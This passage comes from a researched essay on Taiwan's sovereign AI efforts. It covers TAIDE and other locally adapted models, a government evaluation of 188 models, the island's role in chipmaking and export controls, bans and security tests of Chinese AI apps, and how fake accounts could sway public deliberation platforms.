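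Later training can have a disproportionate effect on a model's answers, as the mainland sample answers used to train the academy's CKIP model suggest. If TAIDE's Gemma version received the same 43 billion added tokens as its predecessor, they would equal less than 0.4 per cent of Gemma's original training text, but a few thousand well-chosen examples could still shift its answers in Taiwan's favour. Developers can correct only the answers they think to test, so it is hard to know what the examples have missed. Researchers could put Ko's 16 pairs of opposing statements to Gemma and to TAIDE in both scripts to see which answers the Taiwanese training had changed, but no such comparison is known.

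### The government's test of 188 models

Taiwan's largest published comparison of AI models came from the AI Evaluation Center of the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA). The center had tested 163 models by July 2026, according to 中央社's *林宜敬：AIEC以台灣觀點評測模型 主權AI可創造商機* (2026), and 188 by September. The models came from the United States, Europe, China, Taiwan and elsewhere.

The test had three parts. For the first two, language and knowledge of society, the centre used Chinese and social studies questions from the past five years of Taiwan's university entrance exam, as 邱 (2026) reports in *讓你的AI懂臺灣！數位發展部公布臺灣主權AI評測結果，攜手產官打造可信任AI生態系*. The third part was about "Taiwan values". Lin Yi-jing, the digital minister, said it covered subjects on which Taiwan's government and opposition agree but differ from China. One was the media's relationship with the government. The expected answer in Taiwan is that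 the media keep watch on the government, while in China it is that they speak for it.

*數發部台灣主權AI評測出爐 本土模型「雅婷智慧」奪第4* (吳, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came first, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and a model from the Taiwanese company Yating. Lin praised Yating's model for coming so close to the top three with 30 billion weights, when each of them had more than a trillion. Models from APMIC, another Taiwanese company, and the electronics manufacturer Hon Hai's research institute were in the top 20. Neither account gives TAIDE's result.

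American models did best on the test of Taiwanese language, society and values. This seems to conflict with one of Lin's arguments for sovereign AI, that a model usually has the viewpoint and ideology of the country that trained it. The choice of questions explains part of the result. Most Americans also think that the media should keep watch on the government, so the values questions can distinguish Taiwanese views from Beijing's but not from American ones. The published ranking also combines all three parts of the test, so a large model could rank high mainly by doing well on exam questions.

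The rule about agreement between the parties keeps the ministry out of domestic politics. It also excludes the questions on which Taiwanese users most need careful answers, such as what to call their state. Ko's studies did include questions about Taiwan's status, and the answers often varied with the script or language of the question.

### Other Taiwanese models

Most of the other well-known Taiwanese models also have American bases. MediaTek, a chip designer, built the two versions of Breeze 2 on Llama 3.1 and 3.2. It used 898 gigabytes of text, according to *The Breeze 2 Herd of Models* (Hsu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). That is six times as much as TAIDE's Llama 3 version used. Nearly half came from web crawls, and 60 gigabytes came from forums and similar discussions. Training the larger version took 16,620 chip-hours, about seven times as many as TAIDE took. A developer willing to use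 web text can therefore train on a much larger scale than one that negotiates for licences, and its data includes more of the arguments that official documents leave out.

Breeze 2 also uses a model from China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory's InternViT, to process images. Hsu and colleagues chose it partly because it recognised Chinese characters in pictures better than other models did. InternViT is a less obvious channel for political views than the base model, which writes the answers, but its inclusion makes "built on Llama" an incomplete description of Breeze 2's origins.

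Twinkle AI, the community of developers that uses the government's text corpus, adapted a small version of Google's Gemma 3. APMIC funded that work, according to *gemma-3-4B-T1-it*. APMIC has itself adapted the 12-billion-weight version, according to *ACE gemma 3 12b it fp8*. At a ministry event in December 2026, APMIC said it was using Taiwanese text in models for law, cyber security and finance, 報新聞 reports.

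Some developers start from Chinese models. *Qwen2.5-Taiwan-7B-Instruct*, by a developer known as benchang1110, adapts Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The developer replaced Simplified Chinese tokens with Traditional ones, then tuned the model on Taiwanese instructions. Replacing tokens leaves the associations the model learned from mainland text in place until further training alters them.

Models derived from TAIDE can have even more mixed origins. PromptLayer's *Llama-3.1-TAIDE-R1-8B-Chat* describes a model that an outside developer made by merging TAIDE's weights with those of a Llama model to which DeepSeek had transferred the skills of its own R1. The merged model has an American base and later training from both Taiwan and China. A team can't control such combinations once it publishes its weights.

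Private money may allow more ambitious work. The TAIONE Open Source Foundation, which started on 30 July 2026, plans to spend NT$300 million (roughly US$9 million) over three years on open-source AI engineering, training people and sovereign AI (Jing, 2026, *TAIONE foundation launches with NT$300 million*). Days later, the computer maker Wistron promised three years of support for what it called Taiwan's first open-source language model, and 2.4 million hours of computing capacity in 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Wistron backs Taiwan's sovereign AI effort with 2.4 million computing hours*). The weights of Taiwan-LLM and TAIDE were already public, so the model would be the first only under a stricter definition of open source, such as one that also requires publishing the training text and code.

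If Wistron's figure refers to hours on single chips as fast as TAIDE's, those hours would be enough to train a model of TAIDE's size on 12 trillion tokens more than three times. Taiwanese developers would then no longer have to adapt foreign models for lack of computing power. But all the Traditional Chinese text they could collect would be a small fraction of 12 trillion tokens, so a model pretrained in Taiwan without a foreign base would still learn mostly from foreign writing.

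### Can a model with an American base be sovereign?

TAIDE is not sovereign under Chang Chung-hsin's strict definition, which rules out foreign technology, but its defenders use looser definitions. 戴豪君, a scholar at Shih Hsin University, argues in Newtalk's *AI 主權非「全都自己來」* (2026) that no country has to build everything itself, from chips to models, and that Taiwan should begin by identifying its strengths and weaknesses. APMIC's *Pushing the Limits of Gemma 3* (2026) defines sovereignty as the ability to adapt and run global models independently. APMIC sells services for doing this.

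The argument is strongest on control. Foreign users of two Anthropic models lost access in June 2026, but no foreign company can switch off weights that Taiwan has already downloaded. The servers are in Taiwan and subject to Taiwanese law, which is the other reason Lin gives for wanting sovereign AI. The data users enter can also stay in Taiwan.

A critic can answer that Taiwan controls only the copy it already has. Models improve quickly, and Meta or Google could stop publishing weights or attach new conditions. MediaTek released Breeze 2 under Meta's licence and Twinkle AI released its model under Google's, so Taiwanese developers already pass on terms that American companies wrote. Qwen2.5-Taiwan, which has a Chinese base model, uses the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence that restricts developers less than Meta's or Google's.

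TAIDE's move from Meta's models to Google's in 2025 partly eases this concern, because the team could reuse its Taiwanese text with the new base. As long as several companies publish good models, none can dictate terms to Taiwan. But both of TAIDE's suppliers are subject to the US government, and official restrictions on Chinese AI make Qwen an unlikely replacement. A version based on a model from the French company Mistral would have spread the risk more widely.

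Local control also protects users only as well as local law does. In Domino Theory's *Is Sovereign AI Anti-Democratic or the Key to Securing Taiwan's Democracy*, one expert calls Taiwan's privacy law "far from adequate" and says the government has sometimes misused personal information. Another says Taiwan needs privacy reform before anyone adds personal data to TAIDE. Keeping data from an American company means giving it to a Taiwanese agency, and people may have good reasons to distrust either one.

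Taiwan Insight's *TAIDE* (2024) presents the project as insurance against external shocks and as an early investment like the one Taiwan made in chips. If foreign suppliers cut Taiwan off, its schools and offices could keep using TAIDE, which in 2024 was about as good as GPT-3.5 at office tasks, but they would lose the top three models in the government's test.

### Who chose TAIDE's values

TAIDE's slides include a step called "aligning with Taiwan values", but no known public document says what those values are or who chose them. The project's website names 12 contributors, 11 of them researchers in computing or related fields and one a lawyer. Models generated the sample conversations about values, so people may never have considered some of the choices.

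The TAIDE team had contact with the public when it presented its work at a conference in August 2023 and when it joined a campaign in February 2024 that let teachers upload data. Teachers who did so influenced the training material, but the timeline lists no discussion of how TAIDE should answer disputed questions. Audrey Tang's claim that the 2023 workshops shaped the model is still the only evidence of public deliberation behind it.

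When legislators discussed the government's plans for training data, Ko Chih-en of the opposition KMT called for political neutrality and warned that whoever controls the underlying information shapes what the AI produces, according to t.media. The ministry's rule of testing only values that the parties share partly addresses this concern. But officials still decided which values the parties share, and the public may not agree on those values even if politicians do.

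The private Taiwanese company iKala proposed an updated version of the TMMLU+ test, with questions in 66 fields, as the standard for judging whether a model understands Taiwan, in a sponsored article in 數位時代 in September 2026. *The development of the 'Taiwanese ChatGPT'* (Jao, 2024) studied public opinion about TAIDE. Such research can show how people receive a model, but it gives them no part in designing it.

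Public influence on a Taiwanese model is best documented for Taiwan-LLM. Lin and Chen let users mark its answers as good or bad and trained it on 20,000 pieces of feedback, keeping only answers that users had liked. They also published results for a version trained without this feedback, the kind of comparison that TAIDE lacks. The smaller model averaged 47.62 per cent with the feedback and 47.44 per cent without it. Those scores measure skills such as reading and summarising, so they don't show whether the feedback brought the model's answers closer to what users wanted. The users were volunteers who judged one answer at a time, without discussing what a good answer would be.

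## Taiwan's chips as a claim to democratic AI

The chips that trained TAIDE can more reasonably be called Taiwanese than its base model can. NVIDIA designed them in California, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips for other companies to sell, manufactured them. In the hardware sense of democratic provenance, AI counts as democratic if democracies make its chips or control who can buy them. A chip can meet one condition without the other. For example, an NVIDIA processor smuggled to Shenzhen was made in a democracy, but no democratic government controls its use.

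### The steps in making an AI chip

Making a chip starts with designing its circuits. The American companies NVIDIA and Broadcom had the highest revenue in 2025 among companies that design chips without owning factories, according to TrendForce's *AI Compute Demand Drives 44% YoY Growth* (2026). Google and Amazon also commission their own chips. According to t.media, the Taiwanese companies MediaTek and Alchip help with Google's and Amazon's chips, respectively.

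A factory, or fab, then prints the circuits in layers on a disc of silicon. The finest layers require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The factory cuts the disc into small rectangles called dies. Packaging joins the dies to stacks of fast memory, and server makers build the finished chips into computers for data centres.

| Step | Main suppliers | Taiwanese companies' share |
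|---|---|---|
| Design | NVIDIA, Broadcom | Small; they mostly assist American designers |
| Lithography machines | ASML | None of the most advanced machines |
| Fabrication | TSMC | About 78% of contract chipmaking; over 90% of the most advanced chips |
| Memory for AI chips | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | Almost none |
| Packaging | TSMC, ASE | Over 70% of outsourced work, together with Chinese companies |
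| Servers | Foxconn, Quanta, Wiwynn | Over 90% of AI servers |

The 78 per cent figure comes from *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026), a book by Taiwan's representative in Singapore. It matches TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026), which gives TSMC 72.5 per cent of the market and its Taiwanese rival UMC 3.9 per cent. Two smaller Taiwanese companies add a little under 1 per cent each.

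DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (2026) reports that TSMC makes over 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. TrendForce's estimate for 2021 was lower, at 71 per cent of advanced capacity, probably because it counted older processes as advanced. Zeng (2026), of the research firm IDC, gives only the combined Taiwanese and Chinese share of packaging. The server figure is from Business Sweden's *Taiwan’s Leadership in the Global AI Supply Chain Stays Firm*.

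Most of these figures are based on companies' nationality. TSMC's revenue includes what it earns from plants abroad, and Taiwanese server makers assemble much of their output in other countries, such as Mexico. The island's own share is therefore smaller, although the memory that Micron, an American company, makes there partly offsets the difference.

### "Democracy chips" and "non-red" supply chains

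In August 2024 President Lai said that Taiwan would work with like-minded partners on "democracy chips", according to DIGITIMES's *Taiwan president urges regional de-risking and trade partnerships amid supply chain shifts*. Since then he has more often used "non-red supply chain", meaning a supply chain that excludes China. Global Taiwan Institute's *Better Ahead Than Red* (2025) dates his first outline of the idea to February 2025. In January 2026 Taiwan and the United States signed a joint statement on the Pax Silica Declaration, an American-led effort to secure supplies for AI and chips. That March Lai told American chip executives that the two countries were jointly safeguarding "economic security, technological resilience, and democratic values", according to Taiwan's Presidential Office's *President Lai meets Semiconductor Industry Association delegation* (2026).

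The phrase "non-red supply chains" is older than Lai's presidency. Domino Theory's *Taiwan's Posturing Over Non-Red Supply Chains* traces it to Kung Ming-hsin, now economy minister, in about 2019. The KMT replied at the time that such a policy would "crush industries to death" and that Taiwan should stay neutral in the US-China trade war.

Companies have reasons to use this language too. W. Patrick Wilson, a vice president at MediaTek, said that being "respected as a fellow democratic ally" adds value in the market. But Domino Theory found in MediaTek's annual reports that the company's investment in China more than doubled between 2018 and 2023. Chipmaking also requires rare earths, and China has a near monopoly on processing them. Palmer Luckey, founder of the American arms company Anduril, pointed out that a company can obey every US rule on Chinese suppliers and still depend on Chinese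 minerals that reach it through a friendly country.

Officials have also used the chip industry to justify TAIDE. According to Focus Taiwan, Premier Cho said in May 2024 that Taiwan had to keep up with AI to maintain its key position in the chip supply chain. *Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine (TAIDE)*, a government text on Keelung Prison's website, calls a Taiwan-specific model "one of the most vital tasks" in keeping that position.

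The connection is weak, because NVIDIA and Apple buy from TSMC for the quality of its chips and would do so even if Taiwan had no language model. The officials may have meant that chips alone would not secure Taiwan's place in an economy built on AI. That is a reasonable argument for funding software, but it is irrelevant to whether TAIDE is democratic.

### From democratic chips to democratic AI

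Lai's speeches are about secure supplies and trusted partners. To reach the conclusion that AI itself is democratic, a defender would need an argument like this:

1. Nobody can train a leading AI model without large numbers of advanced chips.
2. Democracies make those chips and control who gets them.
3. Democracies use that control to favour developers who answer to the public.
4. Therefore, AI that runs on those chips is democratic.

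Leading models need advanced chips. Chinese buyers pay smugglers for them, which suggests that older chips don't work as well. But adapting an existing model takes far fewer chips. TAIDE's adaptation took four days on the equivalent of 24. A government without the newest chips would struggle to train the largest models but could still tune a chatbot to repeat its propaganda.

Democracies also make nearly all the most advanced chips, but they have much less control over who buys them, and they do not always use that control to favour accountable developers. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let NVIDIA sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, which answer to Beijing, if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue.

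The conclusion would not follow even if democracies did all this perfectly, because a chip performs the same arithmetic on any text. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 NVIDIA H800 chips. TSMC made these chips, and NVIDIA designed them to comply with the American export rules then in force. If chips made a model democratic, V3 would be democratic, even though Chinese law requires public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". The hardware argument is weaker here than the general argument from provenance to legitimacy, because a developer's country at least determines which laws bind it.

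A more modest claim, that chips give democracies power, is still defensible. Democracies can use their control of the chip supply to slow a hostile government's progress in AI or to demand something in return for access. How much power this gives them depends on whether the controls work.

### The Huawei dies and Taiwan's export controls

In 2020, American rules cut the Chinese company Huawei off from TSMC. In October 2024, the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor, the Ascend 910B, and found a die made by TSMC. TSMC told the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese designer whose order matched the die. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, later reported that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies, enough for about a million units of Huawei's next processor,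 which uses two dies.

The case shows that a factory may know little about its customers. TSMC received a design from a company it was allowed to serve but could not directly see who would use the product. In November 2024, the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop making certain advanced AI chips for Chinese customers. The order could apply to factories in Taiwan because American rules also cover foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

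Smugglers get around export controls after the chips have left the factory. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA's H100 and H200 chips to China and other restricted destinations.

In June 2025 Taiwan added its own controls when its trade administration put Huawei and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, on a list of 601 organisations and people. Taiwanese companies need a permit to export strategic high-tech goods to anyone on the list. American rules already kept TSMC's advanced chips from Huawei, so the listing mattered more for materials, equipment and expertise from smaller Taiwanese suppliers. It also gave Taiwan's government a legal power that did not depend on the United States.

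SMIC has kept growing. TrendForce reports that its revenue rose 20 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, to more than $3 billion, and that it held 5.4 per cent of the market. Much of the growth came from ordinary chips for computers and consumer goods, so it is poor evidence that the listing failed.

### Keeping the newest processes at home

Chipmakers name each generation of technology in nanometres, and newer generations have smaller numbers. Taiwan's government has long wanted factories abroad to stay at least one generation behind those at home, but it has not applied the rule consistently. Bamboo Works' *Taiwan lifts advanced chip manufacturing export restrictions for U.S* reports that J.W. Kuo, then economy minister, said TSMC could decide for itself whether to use its 2-nanometre process in America. Later in 2025, Premier Cho said plants in the United States would have to stay one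 generation behind, with a penalty for violations, according to TweakTown's *Taiwan government enforces 'silicon shield' by restricting TSMC from exporting high-end tech*.

A rule of this kind delays a transfer but does not prevent it. TSMC's next process, at 1.4 nanometres, is due to enter commercial production in 2028 (Focus Taiwan, *Mass production of A14 process slated for 2028*, 2026). On 4 December 2026, TSMC broke ground on a fifth factory in Arizona that will make 1.4-nanometre chips (Focal News, *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Phoenix Fab as Trump Inflates Investment Figure*, 2026). The factory would comply with a one-generation gap as long as TSMC had a newer process running in Taiwan by the time it opened.

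### The trade deal and TSMC's American factories

In January 2026 Taiwan and the United States signed a memorandum on investment, and a trade agreement followed in February. Taiwanese companies were to invest at least $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan's government was to provide credit guarantees for another $250 billion. In return, the United States agreed to cap its general tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15 per cent and offered chipmakers relief from special duties on semiconductors. While building a factory in America, a company could import chips from Taiwan duty-free, up to 2.5 times the factory's planned capacity.

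Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the aim was to bring 40 per cent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States. Cheng Li-chiun, who led Taiwan's negotiators, called that impossible.

TSMC's own commitment has grown quickly. EconoTimes' *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion* (2026) puts its total pledge at $12 billion in May 2020, more than $65 billion by April 2024 and $165 billion in March 2025. In July 2026 the company added $100 billion for four more factories and packaging plants, bringing the total to $265 billion and 12 facilities. At the December ceremony Trump put the figure at $365 billion, but a TSMC spokesperson told Focal News that its commitment had not changed.

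These sums are a poor guide to how much production will move, or when. TSMC's first Arizona factory has produced chips in volume since late 2024, and its second should start in 2027. IntelliNews' *Limited shift of TSMC's advanced chips to US expected* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the economist Lien Hsien-ming expected less than 15 per cent of TSMC's most advanced production to be in the United States by 2029. TrendForce's forecasts cover all companies and a longer period. Evertiq's *US to hold over 20% of advanced chip capacity by 2030* (2025) reports that in March 2025 TrendForce expected Taiwan's share of advanced capacity to fall to 58 per cent by 2030. SemiMedia reports a TrendForce forecast of about 55 per cent. None of these forecasts supports Trump's talk of America having half the chip market by the time he leaves office in January 2029.

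### Does moving production weaken Taiwan?

A chip from Arizona has as good a claim to democratic provenance as one from Tainan. For the alliance that Lai describes, the Arizona chip may even be better, since an earthquake or a blockade of Taiwan could not stop its production. But Taiwan's bargaining power depends on other countries needing factories on the island. Taiwanese people call this dependence the "silicon shield", hoping it will deter China from attacking and give the United States a reason to help if China does.

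Lai's slogan supports a policy that could hurt Taiwan. Domino Theory observes that the reasons for diversifying away from China also apply to Taiwan. Satoshi Inomata, a Japanese trade researcher, told the magazine that TSMC could thrive abroad while people in Taiwan lost jobs and their government lost "bargaining power vis-a-vis allied countries" in a crisis.

The government answers that the factories at home will grow faster. Kung, the economy minister, said in July 2026 that TSMC had announced 16 factories and packaging plants for Taiwan and that America would not build as many (Tseng, Lin and Chao, *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity*, 2026). After TSMC's announcement later that month, the cabinet promised to help it find land, water and electricity (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan*, 2026). J. Travis Mosier, a former US Commerce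 Department official, expects TSMC to keep its "crown jewels" in Taiwan while Arizona gets a rising share of a growing business (AmCham Taiwan, *How Long Can Taiwan Ride the AI Wave?*, 2026).

Kung's comparison is correct but incomplete. Taiwan's leverage depends on whether customers have an alternative, so Taiwan could lose it while still making most of the world's advanced chips. If factories in Arizona could supply the American army and the largest AI companies through a long blockade, Washington would have less reason to break the blockade. Most chips from TSMC's Arizona factories still go back to Taiwan for final packaging, t.media reports, and this has so far limited the risk. The packaging plants planned for Arizona would remove this dependence on Taiwan.

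### Who decides about chips, power and land

TSMC's managers decide where to build, subject to government approval. The government's development fund owns about 6 per cent of the company, but the government had a limited role in the $165 billion plan that TSMC announced in March 2025. Premier Cho said the government had kept in close contact with TSMC but learned from the announcement that the deal was final, according to the Taipei Times (2025). The cabinet promised a legal review afterwards.

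The public has had even less say over exports. Officials in Washington and Taipei wrote the controls, and no known public deliberation in Taiwan has considered who should be able to buy the country's chips. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' workshops and its 2024 poll covered other subjects. Negotiators settled the trade deal in private and promised to send it to the legislature, which would give elected representatives a vote only after the terms were fixed.

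Voters have had a direct say on electricity, and chip factories use huge amounts of it. In a referendum in August 2025, about 74 per cent voted to restart the Maanshan nuclear plant, Taiwan's last to close, if regulators found it safe. The proposal failed because it needed the support of a quarter of all eligible voters, about 5 million, and received 4.3 million votes. Supporters had cited the needs of the chip industry, but the question was only about the plant.

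Residents have had the most influence over decisions about land. In June 2023 the Hsinchu Science Park administration announced that the cabinet had approved an expansion at Longtan, in northern Taiwan, mainly for TSMC. The administration had posted an outline for public comment ten days earlier. The plan covered 158.59 hectares, mostly farmland, according to the Taipei Times. Private owners held about 88 per cent of the land the state wanted to acquire. Residents formed groups to fight displacement and environmental damage, and TSMC withdrew that October.

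Many of them later changed their minds. HotHardware's *TSMC reboots 1.4nm chip fab plan as local resistance evaporates* reports that owners saw jobs and rising property prices in the cities that got factories instead, and petitioned to bring the project back. The park held two public hearings, in late 2025 and early 2026. *TSMC seeks approval for advanced fab in expanded Hsinchu Science Park* (Chang and Huang, 2026) reports that in May the park said it would send a new plan to the National Science and Technology Council. The revised site covers 104.19 hectares, about a third less than in 2023.

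Residents of Longtan stopped TSMC's plan for a factory to make the most advanced chips, then helped to revive it on a smaller site. Their opposition changed the result, whereas no known record shows that public input did so in the AI assemblies or TAIDE. But the residents' influence came from owning land and organising a protest, and it extended only to whether and where TSMC could build, not to who would buy the chips or what models those customers would train.

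## Security restrictions and open deliberation

Residents of Longtan could read the plan for their land, attend hearings and organise against it. Taiwan's security rules for AI are harder for the public to examine or contest, because officials made most of the decisions quickly and share some of the results only with other officials. Security also affects deliberation, since Beijing's fake accounts may be able to join a platform that is open to every Taiwanese voter.

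### The 2025 ban on DeepSeek

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled American ones. Eleven days later the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) told public bodies not to use the company's products, and on 3 February Premier Cho Jung-tai announced a full ban in government agencies.

The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *DeepSeek Prohibited in Government Agencies to Prevent Cybersecurity Risk* gives the original reasons for the ban. The ministry classified DeepSeek as a danger to national cyber security because it was a Chinese product and users' data might cross the border or leak. The statement cites no test of the software. According to the Taipei Times, Cho added concerns about copyright, censorship and bias in the training data.

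The ban on DeepSeek covers employees of central and local government, public schools, state-owned enterprises, government-funded foundations and bodies working on critical infrastructure. Public universities and research institutions can still use it with approval, and the science minister advised them to run it on computers that hold no personal data. In May 2025 the government also changed its template procurement contracts to bar contractors from using DeepSeek in work for the state, according to the Executive Yuan's *行政院國家資通安全會報第46次委員會議資料*. Private citizens and companies remained free to use it.

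The ban relied on principles that the cabinet issued in 2019 as administrative rules rather than a law. They let the responsible authority list dangerous suppliers and products after consulting other agencies. According to MODA's 2022 report to the legislature, the cabinet told agencies in December 2020 to find and replace all "mainland-brand" technology, including software and services. Agencies were therefore already supposed to avoid Chinese chatbots before DeepSeek became famous.

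Lee Yen-hsiu, a legislator from the opposition KMT, complained that MODA had not explained the ban properly. Lee also questioned the breadth of the 2019 principles and warned that they could harm research and students' learning. The exception for universities addresses part of that objection but does not cover teachers at public schools.

The National Institute of Cyber Security's *DeepSeek AI 離線下載模型資安測試報告* provided stronger evidence about the model itself. The institute tested the downloadable version, found its safeguards weak, and advised against using the model for any purpose, even on an organisation's own computers. Wider restrictions were still undecided in March, when Chung (2025) reported in *Restrictions on DeepSeek AI pending observations* that they would be necessary only if DeepSeek was sending Taiwanese users' personal information to Tencent's servers or ByteDance's platforms.

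### The National Security Bureau's tests

In July 2025 the National Security Bureau, Taiwan's top intelligence agency, reported security flaws in popular Chinese apps, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan NSB* (2025). That November it published tests of five Chinese AI apps: DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Baidu's Yiyan (Ernie), Alibaba's Tongyi (Qwen) and Tencent's Yuanbao.

The bureau worked with two criminal investigation agencies and cited its powers under the National Intelligence Services Act. The first part of the inspection checked each app against 15 security indicators on matters such as personal data, permissions and biometric information. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan warns of biases, data breach in Deepseek, other Chinese AI* (2025) reports that Tongyi failed 11 indicators, Doubao and Yuanbao 10 each, Yiyan nine and DeepSeek eight. All five apps asked for the user's location, collected screenshots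 and made users accept unreasonable privacy terms.

The second part used 10 indicators to examine what the apps wrote. All five produced statements that Taiwan is not a country and is an inalienable part of China. They also avoided terms such as "human rights" and "Tiananmen Square Massacre". The bureau concluded that the Chinese government censors and controls the systems' data.

The findings on content have some independent support. For *Controlling information in the age of AI*, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders questioned DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen in Simplified Chinese from accounts set to New York, and it describes propaganda and censorship as "baked into" the chatbots. The security scores are harder to interpret. Every app in the test was Chinese, so the scores do not show whether ChatGPT or a Taiwanese app would have done better. The scores are also for phone apps, whereas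 a model that an agency downloads and runs on its own server cannot collect a user's location unless someone adds software that does.

DeepSeek had the fewest failures but was the only one of the five that the government had banned by name. Focus Taiwan reported on 16 November that the public sector had no ban on the other four. Four days later the deputy digital minister, Isabel Hou, told legislators that agencies could not use any AI application developed in China, according to the Taipei Times. The 2020 order on mainland brands probably explains the contradiction, because it covers all five apps without naming them. If the state news agency misread the rule, some officials probably did too. Agencies made more than 50 queries about dangerous products in 2025, according to the Executive Yuan's slides.

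### Turning the restrictions into law

MODA had been working since 2023 to move the restrictions from cabinet rules into the Cyber Security Management Act, to satisfy the legal principle that such restrictions need a basis in statute. It held six workshops and 16 briefings on the amendments and took comments on the Join platform for 60 days. MODA's slides on the bill list 1,778 participants and 691 comments by the end of November 2023. The consultation covered the whole bill, including staffing and fines, so these numbers do not measure interest in Chinese products.

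The legislature passed the amendments to the Cyber Security Management Act on 29 August 2025, according to Focus Taiwan's *Amended cyber security law tightens supervision, raises breach fines* (2025). The president's opponents controlled the chamber, so the law had support beyond the governing party. Article 11 of the Act bars government agencies from downloading, installing or using products that endanger national cyber security. An agency with no alternative can get an exception if its own security chief, its supervising agency's security chief and MODA all approve. The Act lets each sector's regulator decide whether to impose a ban for state enterprises and operators of critical infrastructure.

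MODA then wrote rules for deciding which products are dangerous. It gave the public seven days to comment, from 17 to 24 November 2025, and its summary of the consultation lists two responses. One came from a Join user named Ryan, who asked how an agency could stop its staff from using a product if it was not allowed to tell them the product had been found dangerous. MODA promised to clarify the wording about disclosure. The final rules do not prohibit agencies from sharing findings internally, so this comment may have changed the text.

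The other response, from the American Chamber of Commerce in Taiwan, asked for 60 days of consultation, a grace period, clearer criteria and a chance for companies to be heard before a decision. MODA replied that a short consultation was enough because the rules only put existing policy into a regulation, bound government bodies and had no substantive effect on the public's rights. It said companies could appeal through the ordinary administrative routes where the law allowed it.

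| Decision | Who made it | Main basis | Public's role | Appeal or exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek ban, early 2025 | MODA and the premier | Chinese origin and fear of leaks | None under the 2019 principles | Agencies can seek exceptions |
| Warning about five apps, November 2025 | National Security Bureau | Its own tests | None in the inspection | Not needed, since the warning was only advice |
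| Amended Act, August 2025 | Legislature | Need for a statutory basis | 60 days of comments, workshops and briefings | Agencies can seek exceptions |
| Review rules, December 2025 | MODA, with cabinet approval | The Act and existing policy | Seven days of comments | Administrative appeal where the law allows it |

Restrictions and warnings have also spread beyond government offices. In December 2025 the interior ministry used the anti-fraud law to order a one-year block on the Chinese social media app Xiaohongshu, saying the company had not responded to requests for cooperation over scams. KMT chair Cheng Li-wun criticised the block as a restriction on internet freedom. In January 2026 MODA gave education authorities a list of high-risk apps that included TikTok, WeChat and Xiaohongshu, according to Taiwanese media reports cited in Taiwan Security Monitor's *Taiwan Affairs Office*. A spokesperson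 for Beijing's Taiwan office accused the governing party of hyping the risks. Hou had said in November that a wider ban on Chinese AI was "an option to be considered".

### Could Beijing flood a public deliberation?

According to the Taipei Times, the National Security Bureau told the legislature in April 2026 that it had identified about 13,000 suspicious accounts and 860,000 disputed messages made with generative AI. It expected China to interfere in that November's local elections. The bureau counted accounts across the internet, so the figures do not measure attacks on Join or Polis. But if Join accepted all 13,000 accounts, their operators could push any petition past the 5,000 signatures that require an official reply.

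Polis makes some attacks harder and others easier. In the earlier example, one group had 80 people and another had 20. Statement X had 80 per cent support overall but little in the smaller group, while Y had 65 per cent in both. If an attacker added 20 fake accounts that agreed with X, disagreed with Y and otherwise voted like the smaller group, X's overall support would rise only from 80 to 83 per cent. But its consensus score would jump from 0.21 to 0.56, while Y's would fall from 0.41 to about 0.22. An attacker who can infiltrate a small group therefore gains a lot of influence. The attacker would first have to learn how the group votes, which is possible on a platform that publishes its results as they come in.

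Identity checks make fake accounts harder to create. In a talk on the website of Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Audrey Tang described a free app that gives every citizen a digital signature, which could limit each person to one account. But users would lose their anonymity, and a Taiwanese employee of a company in Shanghai may not want to give an opinion on China through an account linked to a real name. A check based on citizenship would also exclude migrant workers, even though Taiwan's AI rules affect them too.

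Taiwan's contact tracing during the pandemic suggests a partial solution. A visitor scanned a shop's code and texted a random number to the authorities. The shop did not learn the visitor's phone number, and the telephone company did not know which shop the number belonged to. A deliberation could separate participants' identities from their votes in the same way, with one body confirming that each participant is a real resident and another recording the votes anonymously. Participants would still have to trust the two bodies not to combine their records.

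Random invitations are a stronger defence against outsiders. Suppose an attacker controlled 1,000 of 25 million mobile numbers when MODA sent 200,000 texts for its 2024 poll. The attacker could expect eight invitations and, if all eight led to valid replies, about two of the 450 places. By opening an account with each number, the same attacker could have outvoted all 403 participants in the open Polis survey of 2023. But random invitations leave out interested people who don't happen to receive one.

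Moderation can remove spam and repeated statements, but it gives moderators a lot of power, as the Uber debate showed. Tang has said that the government distinguishes foreign manipulation from domestic political accusations, but the wording of a statement often doesn't reveal its origin. A Taiwanese voter who favours unification may use the same words as a Chinese official, so a moderator who deletes a statement to stop Chinese manipulation may silence a citizen.

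Voting without replies discourages trolls but does nothing to stop fake votes. It also prevents honest participants from correcting a false claim directly or asking its author for evidence. Small online groups like those in the 2024 poll allow such exchanges and would be much harder for an attacker to flood than a public comment section.

### May a threatened democracy skip deliberation?

A defender of Taiwan's approach could argue as follows:

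1. Security decisions depend on information that the government must keep secret.
2. They often cannot wait for a public deliberation.
3. An open deliberation would give Beijing a chance to influence the result.
4. Elected politicians answer for the decisions.
5. Therefore, the government may make them without public deliberation.

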